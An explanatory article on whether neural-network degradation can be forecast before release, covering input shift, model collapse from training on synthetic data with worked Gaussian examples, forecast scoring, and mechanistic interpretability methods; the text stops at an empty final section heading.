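# Can we predict how a trained neural network will degrade before it is deployed?

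## What degradation means and what a forecast must state

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends far more on numbers set during training than on rules written by a programmer. Developers use these networks to sort images, translate, write code and hold conversations. They test each network before release, but some still perform worse in use than the tests suggested, or become worse later. Degradation is a fall in the quality or reliability of a network's behaviour. Its three possible causes are new inputs, further training and changes in the system around the network. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can forecast degradation before release, and about how much examining the network's internals would help.

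### The parts of a network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, and passes a new list to the next layer. The weights stay fixed while the network is in use, but the numbers each layer produces, called activations, change with the input. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) treats the network as a causal model. The variables are the neurons, which are the individual units that carry activations, and the weights determine how one set of variables produces the next. The pattern of activations for a given input is the network's representation of that input. In an image classifier, the second-to-last layer produces a representation of the picture, and a weighted sum of those numbers determines whether the output is "cat"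 or "lorry".

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate list of activations for each one. Attention heads and feed-forward layers take turns changing these lists. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, at the end of "Anna lent Tom her bicycle, so Tom thanked", a head can bring information about "Anna" forward to the last position, where the model must produce the next word. Feed-forward layers transform the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the software for Claude, the company's language model, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text and runs the computation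 again.

Training sets a network's weights, which start as random numbers generated from an arbitrary value called the random seed. The training program has the network predict the next token of some real text, measures the error, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Pretraining is the long first stage, on a broad mass of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage on selected material, such as example conversations or requests the model should refuse. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, and the model that a company releases is a checkpoint. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) criticize most research for treating the released model as a fixed object rather than a snapshot of a process.

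### Three routes to worse behaviour

A deployed network with frozen weights computes the same function on its thousandth day as on its first. Apart from randomness in how it samples words, any mistake it makes on an input is one it would have made on that input at release. If its performance falls, something other than the network has changed.

A network may degrade because its inputs have shifted. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) tested a range of language models on questions generated from each day's news between January 2020 and December 2024. The models did not change, but over the five years their performance fell by 21.55% on average for true-or-false questions and by 11.33% for multiple choice. Supplying recent news articles with the question could raise accuracy but did not stop the decline. Part of the decline is presumably because the earlier questions were easier,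 since the training data may already report the events behind them. Researchers call inputs like the training data in-distribution, and inputs that differ from them systematically out-of-distribution. The difference can be tiny. In one of the tasks that Huang and colleagues use, a model judges whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and accuracy drops when a lira sign replaces the dollar sign, although the comparison of numbers is the same.

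Degradation can also come from further training, either of the network itself or of a successor. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on harmless data was enough to break a model's safety training. This category also includes training on recycled outputs, which are text or images made by a model. In the language experiments of *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), successive generations of a model learned from model-made text, and all five runs without any corrective measure ended in model collapse. The decay occurred from one generation to the next, not within a generation after its training had ended, so a forecast about recycled outputs concerns models that do not exist yet.

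The software around the network can change too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its programming assistant, in March and April 2026, to three such changes. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning. Once a session had been idle for an hour, a caching bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn. Anthropic had also added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The changes did not affect customers who used the same models directly through the company's programming interface. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm from the length instruction. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

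Outside observers sometimes cannot tell these routes apart. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. They attributed part of the drop to GPT-4 becoming less likely to reason step by step when asked. They could not establish whether new weights, new instructions or something else caused that change, because OpenAI did not disclose how it updated the service.

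Each route to degradation requires the forecaster to find out something different. For a frozen network in fixed software, the forecaster needs to know which inputs will arrive. For further training, they need to know what data someone will choose, and for the surrounding software, what engineers will change. Inspecting the weights before release can provide evidence about how the network would respond to an input, but it cannot reveal bugs that engineers later introduce in the surrounding software, such as a caching error.

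### What a usable forecast contains

"This model may get worse" is hardly a forecast, since no observation could refute it. An outsider with access to the traffic could check a more specific claim, such as this made-up one: "In the first eight weeks after release, with the present system prompt and a mix of users like last month's, between 2 and 8 answers in every 100,000 will claim a web search that never took place." This claim includes a specific failure, a set of assumed conditions and a time span, but it still lacks a score, a baseline and a lead time.

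Naming a failure is of little use without a fixed way to recognise it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, come closest to a complete example. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each kind had its own grader, another language model that labelled answers under fixed instructions, and they used the same graders before and after release. They also froze the predictions before they looked at the outcomes, though the forecasting software included an update they had made after the release. This weakens the claim to have predicted blind, but does not mean that they had seen the outcomes.

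A forecast needs to state both the conditions and the time span it covers. Williams and colleagues present their rates as estimates that hold only for the kind of traffic they sampled. They also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within the life of one deployed model than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated system prompts during deployment. A predicted rate without dates could therefore be accurate for only some of the weeks a model is in use.

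The score is a rule, fixed in advance, for measuring how close the forecast came. The baseline is a simple forecast that the method has to beat, and the obvious one is that nothing will change. That baseline can be hard to beat: GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many of the categories, so copying the old rates would have given accurate forecasts for them. High accuracy is therefore little evidence that a method works unless the method also beats the baseline.

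Lead time is the interval between a warning and the visible failure. A forecast made before release must at least arrive while the developer can still hold the model back. For a warning sign tracked over time, lead time is uninformative without the false-alarm rate, because an alarm that is always on will precede every failure. Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, proposes comparing warning methods only at settings where between 3% and 7% of uneventful cases set off an alarm. He tried this on stock-market crises and a simulated film recommender, not on language models, and no method qualified. One standard method raised alarms in 14 of 38 calm stretches of the market and in 4 of the 16 that led up to a crisis, a higher rate in the calm stretches. Mullett's own detector, at its planned setting, raised none. He acknowledges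 that the market sample is too small to settle much, but the same rule for comparing methods would apply to warnings about neural networks.

### Perplexity, predictive entropy and AUC-ROC

Three quantities recur in the evidence on degradation. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of real text that it did not train on. If the model gave the actual tokens the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

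$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Had the last probability been 1/64, the perplexity would have been 8. Lower perplexity is better. Dai and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot compute perplexity for a commercial model whose owner withholds the probabilities, and that a rise in perplexity does not necessarily mean the model does worse at any task people care about.

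Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, whichever of them turns out to be right:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

The entropy is 2 bits when a model gives four candidate tokens 25% each, and about 0.24 bits when it gives one token 97% and the other three 1% each. Low entropy doesn't guarantee quality, because the model may give 97% to the wrong token. If the right token was one of those at 1%, the perplexity on that token is 100. Entropy can be computed without knowing the correct answer, which makes it attractive as an early signal.

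Lead time can be measured once both hidden and visible decay have dates. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* dates hidden decay mainly from the generation in which entropy falls below half its starting value, and visible decay from the generation in which perplexity rises above five times its best value so far and stays there. Hidden decay came first in all five runs, by a median of two generations. Five runs is a small sample, and the lead depends on the thresholds chosen. For example, a stricter definition of visible decay would have lengthened it.

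AUC-ROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Suppose two wrong answers have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong answer has the higher score in five (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Huang and colleagues score likely correctness instead of risk, which reverses the ranking but leaves the AUC-ROC unchanged.

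AUC-ROC depends only on how a predictor ranks answers by risk. Dividing every risk score by ten leaves it unchanged, so a predictor can be excellent at picking out the answers to distrust but very bad at estimating how many there will be. Forecasts of rates need another kind of score. Williams and colleagues mostly report the factor by which prediction and outcome differ. If the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000, outcomes of 20 and 5 are both errors of a factor of two.

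### Underspecification and four places to look

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that networks with equal test scores behaved very differently under stress tests, even when they differed only in random seed. They found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The usual test score cannot distinguish such networks, so how the one a developer releases behaves under stress is a matter of luck.

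Researchers have proposed four sources for the missing information. Huang and colleagues, at Stanford, use internal mechanisms. Their method, counterfactual simulation, predicts whether an answer is correct by checking whether the network still computes the intermediate quantities behind its earlier successes. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, also see promise in mechanisms, provided that claims about them are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Biderman and colleagues give priority to the course of training. They hope developers will learn to predict a property, then to intervene while it forms, and eventually to design for it. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, prefer geometric markers, which are summary measurements of representations. They compare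 these to blood pressure and cholesterol, which doctors found useful before they understood the biology. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, favour deployment simulation, in which they replay real past conversations through the unreleased model and count the failures. These proposals are partly compatible. Chou's group offers markers as a complement to work on mechanisms, and the OpenAI group wants to run simulation alongside traditional tests.

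## How models decay when trained on recycled outputs

Training on recycled outputs is a good test case for forecasting because researchers can describe the process as a loop in equations, simulate it and partly solve it. Developers generate some recycled outputs, also called synthetic data, on purpose, to stretch a limited supply of good human text or to teach a small model to imitate a larger one. They also collect some by accident when they scrape the web. A model trained on this data produces new text, and some of that text ends up in the training data of later models. Model collapse is the decay of successive models in this loop, although researchers disagree about how much decay, and what kind, counts as collapse.

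### Three errors that compound

In the simplest version of the loop, a developer trains a model on real data, has it generate a dataset of the same size, trains a new model on that dataset alone, and repeats. Researchers call this replacement, because each generation's outputs replace all earlier data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024; preprint 2023) traces the decay to three errors.

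Sampling error is the main reason models decay when trained on recycled outputs. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 tokens of the real text, and the model generates only 1,000 tokens to train its successor. The chance that the word never appears is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a successor that simply copies the frequencies in its training data will give it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. Over many generations, this leaves a single word. Neural networks don't copy frequencies this literally, but rare material is still the most likely to be lost. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated that in a simple model of this kind, the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus.

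The second error comes from limited model capacity. If a developer fits one bell curve to data that form two separate clusters, the curve puts a good deal of probability in the gap between them, where no real data lie. More data would not fix this. On its own, this error would occur only once, since the next generation can reproduce a single bell curve exactly, but in practice it combines with the other two errors.

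The third cause is imperfect optimisation. Even with unlimited data and ample capacity, a model can end up fitting the data poorly, because the procedure that adjusts its weights is biased towards some solutions or because the training objective does not exactly measure how closely the model matches the data.

Each model's errors become part of the next model's training data. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which models lose the rare cases (the tails of the distribution), from late collapse, in which the outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and usually vary much less. They add that greater capacity can help or hurt, because a more flexible model may either average out the noise it inherits or reproduce it more exactly.

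### Nine generations of a small language model

Their main experiment used OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. The fine-tuned model then generated a continuation for every 64-token block of the training text. They trained the next generation on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original, and so on for nine generations. They repeated the whole process five times with different random seeds.

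When no real data was kept, the models' perplexity reportedly worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor. Those models also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real data may not fully explain the difference.

In the published samples, the first model continued a passage about the builders of medieval church towers with text on revival architecture. The fifth generation continued it with a long list of languages, and the ninth with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Since language models often repeat themselves, the researchers tried penalising repetition. The penalty made the models produce less likely continuations, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

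It is unclear how much this shows about large models. The loop used beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation instead of drawing words at random, so some of the narrowing probably comes from how the models generated text and not from the retraining. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) also object to the label "collapse" in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. In the curves of the 2023 preprint, perplexity rose at first, then fell, and settled between 12.5% and 50% above that of the first model. Even a model with 50% higher perplexity is degraded but far from useless. Later generations mostly wrote text that the first model would have found likely, but they also wrote some text that it would never have produced. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues count only this second effect as collapse.

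### A worked example: the drifting mean

The role of the data is easier to see in a much simpler model, where the real data come from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with an unknown mean $\mu$ and a known variance of 1. Training here means averaging 100 samples. The first generation averages 100 real samples and gets $m_1 = \mu + e_1$, where $e_1$ is the sampling error. The average of 100 independent samples with variance 1 has variance 1/100, so the expected square of $e_1$ is 0.01.

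Under replacement, generation $t$ averages 100 samples drawn around its predecessor's estimate, which adds a fresh error of the same size:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_t - \mu = e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_t.$$

The errors are independent and average to zero, so the cross terms vanish when the sum is squared, and the expected squares add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(m_t-\mu)^2\right] = \frac{t}{100}.$$

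Nothing in the process corrects the estimate's drift. After 100 generations the expected squared drift is 1.0, so the estimate is typically one standard deviation from the truth.

Under accumulation, each generation trains on all earlier data, including the real samples, plus 100 new samples from the latest model. At generation $t$ there are $t$ batches. The average of the first $t-1$ batches is simply the previous estimate $m_{t-1}$, and the newest batch averages $m_{t-1}+e_t$. The new estimate is therefore

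$$m_t = \frac{(t-1)\,m_{t-1} + (m_{t-1}+e_t)}{t} = m_{t-1} + \frac{e_t}{t}.$$

The fresh error now enters with a weight of $1/t$, because the new batch is only one of $t$. Squaring and adding as before gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(m_t-\mu)^2\right] = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\frac{1}{k^2} < \frac{1}{100}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 0.0164.$$

However long this loop runs, the expected squared drift never exceeds 1.64 times that of the first model.

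Accumulation's advantage could come from keeping old data or from giving later generations more data. A third loop separates these two effects by having generation $t$ discard all old data but draw $100t$ samples from its predecessor. The expected square of each new error is then $1/(100t)$, so the drift grows like the sum of $1/k$, which has no upper limit but rises extremely slowly.

| Training data of generation $t$ | $t=1$ | $t=10$ | $t=100$ | Long run |
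|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 samples from the last model (replacement) | 0.010 | 0.100 | 1.000 | no limit |
| $100t$ samples from the last model | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.052 | no limit |
| All earlier data plus 100 new samples (accumulation) | 0.010 | 0.0155 | 0.0163 | 0.0164 |

The middle loop would need about $10^{43}$ generations to drift as far as replacement does in 100. An error that provably diverges can therefore grow so slowly that no developer will ever see it become large.

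Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the same pattern for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. With $d$ inputs, $T$ samples per generation and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the test error of generation $n$ is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n \;\;\text{(replacement)}, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\;\text{(accumulation)}.$$

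Earlier work had established the first formula, and they added the second.

The example holds the variance fixed, so it leaves out another kind of decay. If each generation also estimates the variance of its data, the variance tends to shrink. Suresh and colleagues found that with $n$ samples per generation, it falls to about zero after roughly $n$ generations. Shumailov's group had already proved that, for Gaussians under replacement, the variance goes to zero and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean wanders, as in the example above, and would grow even if the variance stayed fixed.

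### Accumulation in real networks

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then compared the two loops in neural networks. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and trained each generation from scratch. Under replacement, the error on held-out stories rose with every architecture and setting they tried. Under accumulation, it stayed level or fell. When they gave the replacement loop as much synthetic text as the accumulation loop had in total, the models still got worse, but more slowly, as the middle row of the table would suggest. Lower-temperature sampling, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often, sped up the decay. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so even the "real" data were synthetic, but keeping them in the training set still protected the models.

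Results outside language were less clear-cut. For a model that generates the shapes of molecules, replacement did most of its damage in the first synthetic generation, while accumulation kept the error roughly constant over eight rounds. For a model that generates faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. So a loop can lose less common details even when its average error is under control. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also cites later theoretical work showing that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

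### Whether small amounts of synthetic data do harm

After 100 generations of accumulation, the dataset in the Gaussian example has 10,000 samples. The expected squared error is 0.0163, more than 160 times the 0.0001 it would be if all the samples were real. The error has stayed bounded, but it is higher than that of the first model, which had only 100 samples.

This waste of data is what Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, are concerned with. They study a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data and ask what happens as the mixture grows. Normally error keeps falling as data increase, a regularity known as a scaling law. For linear regression with $d$ inputs and $n$ examples, a share $p$ of them synthetic, they derive approximately

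$$\text{test error} \approx \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} + p^2c^2,$$

when $n$ is much larger than $d$. The first term is the usual one, and more data shrink it towards zero. In the second, $c^2$ measures how far the synthetic data deviate from the real relationship. This term does not contain $n$, so it sets a floor that no amount of additional data at the same mix can lower.

According to the abstract, synthetic fractions "as little as 1%" can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the same result with a figure of 0.1%. The formula has no threshold at either value, since any fixed synthetic share above zero leaves an error floor, though the floor can be very low. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, a synthetic share of 1% leaves a floor of 0.0001, and the ordinary error falls to that level only when there are 10,000 examples per input. At a share of 10%, the floor is higher, and the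 ordinary error reaches it at 100 examples per input.

The result also depends heavily on two assumptions. Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so a badly transcribed archive of human letters would qualify. They also hold $c^2$ constant as the dataset grows, but a developer with more data may also have a better generator. Under their assumptions, giving synthetic examples less weight does not solve the problem, because the best weight for them is close to zero when real data is plentiful.

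Their experiments agree with the direction of the theory's predictions. In small image classifiers, gains from more data slowed and then levelled off as the synthetic share rose. The language experiments used GPT-2-small, with 124 million weights, on another set of children's stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text delayed the gains from more data, but the expected plateau had not yet appeared. They also compared networks of 12, 18 and 24 layers trained only on synthetic text. The larger networks did better below about 10 billion tokens and worse above about 30 billion. A developer who tested only below 10 billion tokens would have wrongly expected the larger networks to stay ahead with more data.

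Gerstgrasser's result and Dohmatob's are compatible. Gerstgrasser's concerns whether error grows from generation to generation, while Dohmatob's concerns whether more data continue to reduce it. Both results hold in the Gaussian example with accumulation. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which failure should be called "model collapse".

### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Three concern average error on real data: a catastrophic increase, any increase, or an increase without limit over generations. A fourth is a change in the scaling law. The other four concern the model's outputs: their variety shrinks towards zero, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare cases disappear, or the model generates things that the real data would never contain.

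The choice of definition can change whether a result counts as collapse. In one experiment that they discuss, a face generator was trained on its own images, and its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser's team concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Usage is still unsettled. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines collapse as performance that degrades as more synthetic data go into later models, which covers several of the eight definitions.

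For each definition, Schaeffer and colleagues ask how likely the failure is under the conditions they expect at leading AI companies. Training sets grow (Meta's Llama models went from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion), filtering improves, and synthetic data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. They don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit. They do expect models to lose rare cases and some categories, though they can't say how many or how quickly, and they think scaling laws may change. Schaeffer and one other author also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Still, the judgement about rare cases is more credible because it goes against their otherwise reassuring conclusions.

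They also calculate how long total collapse would take. In the word-copying loop described above, the expected number of generations until one word remains is proportional to the dataset's size times the entropy of the original distribution. With a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But a word that occurs three times in the corpus can disappear almost at once, however large the corpus is. Losing rare material would harm the people who depend on it, and Shumailov's group notes that such material often concerns marginalised groups.

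### Rephrasing, verification and networks of models

More recent work suggests that different kinds of synthetic data have different effects. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion weights on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared two kinds of synthetic text from the same generator: existing web pages rewritten in a cleaner style or as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters written from keywords or outlines.

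Rephrased text did no detectable harm. At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds natural web text reached the same error as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster, although rephrased text alone was no faster. Generated textbooks alone gave notably higher error. When they made up one third of the mixture, the results beat pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but at two thirds the results were worse. A plausible reason is that a rewritten page keeps the facts and variety of its human source, while a textbook chapter written from keywords draws only on the generator. Each experiment was a single round of training, so the results don't show what happens when the resulting models write the next batch of training text.

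Developers also usually filter outputs before training on them, using human raters, automatic checks or a stronger model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied such a filter, which they call a verifier, in linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the true relationship and rejects any synthetic example that lies too far from it. Rejecting outliers reduces noise, so the next model may improve even without new real data. But the surviving examples also carry the verifier's bias, and over many rounds the model converges on the verifier's estimate. A stricter filter changes only how fast this happens. If the verifier's estimate is 0.2 away from the truth, a model that starts 0.5 away improves until it is about 0.2 away, and one that starts 0.1 away worsens to about the same distance.

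In a test on handwritten digits, a generator that had seen only 500 real images produced clearer digits after 40 rounds with a verifier, but badly degraded ones without one. With a verifier, the long-run outcome depends on the verifier's accuracy, which is also unknown to a forecaster.

Most of this research studies a single model trained on its own outputs, but companies also train on text from one another's models. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent these relationships as a diagram with an arrow from each model to every model that uses its outputs. Real data and models that are no longer updated both count as stable sources. They say a model collapses if its error, relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data, grows without limit over repeated rounds of training. For linear regression and a broad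 class of other statistical methods, they prove that the diagram alone determines which models collapse. A model that is still being updated collapses if no chain of arrows reaches it from a stable source, or if it receives data, even indirectly, from another such model that no stable source reaches.

A model can therefore collapse even if 99% of its training data is real. Suppose three models train only on one another, and a fourth gets the remaining 1% of its data from one of them. The fourth collapses too, because the error of the three grows without limit and a fixed fraction of it keeps reaching the fourth. In another diagram, none of the five models collapses until a frozen one starts learning from a neighbour, and then all five do. Conversely, a model trained entirely on synthetic data does not collapse if the model generating that data doesn't.

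The proof describes infinitely many rounds, so it doesn't show how quickly a model will degrade. In the Gaussian example, a model that took 1% of its samples from a loop under replacement would need about a million generations to reach a squared drift of 1.0 from that source. Wu and colleagues identify which models are exposed, but how exposed they are still depends on the share of data they take from each source.

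### Why a forecast depends on the future data mix

The Gaussian example can accommodate different mixes. Let each generation train on 100 samples, with a share $a$ from the previous model and the rest fresh real data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines a loop of this form for image-type generators. Only the synthetic share carries the old drift forward, so the expected squared drift $D_t$ follows

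$$D_t = a^2 D_{t-1} + \frac{1}{100}, \qquad\text{and levels off at}\qquad \frac{0.01}{1-a^2}.$$

With 50 fresh real samples per generation, it levels off at 0.013. With 10 it levels off at 0.053, with one at 0.50, and with none it grows without limit. All four cases start from the same first model, so nobody could tell which outcome will follow by inspecting that model alone.

Collapse in the larger systems also depends on conditions, and there are more of them to track. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* lists three that earlier studies have identified: how good the first model is, how much real data later generations keep, and how the amount of training data changes over time. Inspecting a model before release can help assess only the first. The others, along with the type of synthetic text, the verifier's bias and the links to other models, depend on decisions that people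 have yet to make. A forecast of collapse therefore has to take the form "if later models train on this mix, then this will happen".

A developer chooses how much of its own synthetic data to train on, so it can use such forecasts to compare plans. But it doesn't control synthetic data from other sources. Shumailov and colleagues doubt that anyone can track machine-written content across the web at scale, and a company that buys or scrapes text usually doesn't know what its suppliers' models trained on.

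Forecasts that state the mix of real and synthetic data have had some success. Kang and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each mix, using runs of up to 100 billion tokens, and predicted the error of the 200-billion-token runs to within 0.41% on average, though only for a single round of training. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) covers six rounds and predicts the loss of rare cases instead of average error. They measure how a model responds to one round of training at selected mixes, then calculate how those responses combine over successive rounds. The method requires the share of synthetic data and the frequency of the rare category, and it gives the probability that the category's most typical examples end up with less than half their original share.

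The researchers finalized their forecasts before running the full loops. For nine of ten kinds of small generative model, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, the error was 16.4 points because the model's response to a round of training changed as the loop went on. They also ran the loop on small pictures of clothing, where counting the pictures in each category would have missed the damage. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

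These models are tiny, with 128 training examples per round in the main setting, and the experimenters set every condition. A forecaster working from a real web scrape would first have to estimate how much of the text was written by machines, and any error in that estimate would carry over into the forecast.

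## The view that forecasts should rest on internal mechanisms

A frozen network given new inputs is in one respect easier to forecast than a series of models trained on recycled outputs, because its weights are already fixed. Some researchers therefore want to work out how a network solves a task and use that to predict where the solution will fail. They look for a mechanism, a set of internal parts that together compute a behaviour, and confirm it by intervening on those parts.

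### Equal scores from different computations

The case for this view starts from underspecification. Lee and colleagues point out that of two models with the same test score, one may rely on sound computation and the other on brittle rules of thumb. Someone who understood both computations could predict which model will fail, and on what.

Their main example is an imagined translation model. The English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" leaves the doctor's gender open, but Spanish requires a choice, and the model writes "el doctor". Suppose a neuron causes the masculine article, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could be detecting either doctors or men, and no training example can show which, but a sentence about a female doctor could. If the neuron detects doctors, we can predict that the model will wrongly give her a masculine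 article too, an error nobody has seen yet.

Knowing the flaws in the training data does not replace examining a model's internal mechanisms. In one well-known language task, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Popular datasets for this task contained clues that made it possible to guess the answer from only one of the two sentences. Lee and colleagues cite later work in which models trained on such data did not necessarily use this shortcut.

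Some proponents of this view set three conditions that a claim about a mechanism must meet before anyone relies on it. It must be falsifiable, meaning that some specified intervention could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism appears across runs and under small changes to the input. It must also be predictive, meaning that it specifies what will happen under conditions nobody has examined yet.

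Lee and colleagues rate four families of current methods, and none meets all three conditions. They rate probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's representations, as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable or predictive. They rate sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many candidate concepts, as not reproducible. They also list common faults in claims about causes. Changing one internal feature often alters several behaviours, or works on one input and not on a similar one. Sometimes several different features seem to control the same behaviour. The ratings are judgements, and Lee and colleagues make no forecasts themselves. They explain what a good forecast from mechanisms would need but do not show that anyone can produce one.

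### Finding a variable inside a network

Huang and colleagues did try to produce such forecasts. Their method builds on the interchange intervention, an experiment in which a researcher runs a network on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another input. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate it on a transformer that classifies sounds. They ran the network on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and saved its activations. Then they ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of the first feed-forward layer with the saved one. The network's raw score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Replacing the output of the second or third feed-forward layer instead also changed the answer.

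That experiment shows that a layer matters but reveals little about what it computes. Causal abstraction is a stricter framework. The researcher first writes down a high-level causal model, a small diagram of the steps that would solve the task. For example, to judge whether a price lies between two bounds, one could check whether it is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then answer yes only if both are true. The network implements this diagram if each variable in it corresponds to some part of the network's representations, and if swapping that part between two inputs changes the answer as the diagram predicts. Huang and colleagues took their diagrams from earlier research.

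The hard part is finding where a variable is. Networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so swapping neurons one at a time can miss it. Distributed Alignment Search looks instead for a subspace, a small set of directions in the space of activations. Let the rows of a matrix $Q$ be perpendicular directions of length 1. If $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{source}}$ are the representations of two inputs at the same place in the network, the swap is

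$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{source}}.$$

The first term is the part of the base that lies outside the subspace, and the second is the part of the source that lies inside it.

For example, suppose there are two neurons, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the base is (5, 0) and the source is (0, 10). Along that direction, the base has a value of $0.6 \times 5 = 3$ and the source has a value of $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. The swap raises the base's value from 3 to 8 by adding five units along the direction, which gives (8, 4). Both neurons change, but whatever the network encodes at right angles to the direction is unaffected.

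The search starts with some $Q$ and makes many swaps between pairs of inputs. After each swap, it compares the network's answer with the answer the diagram predicts, and adjusts $Q$ to make the predicted answer more likely. The network's weights do not change. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs for each task, all from prompts the model had answered correctly. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy. A high value is evidence that the subspace holds the variable.

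### From a mechanism to a prediction

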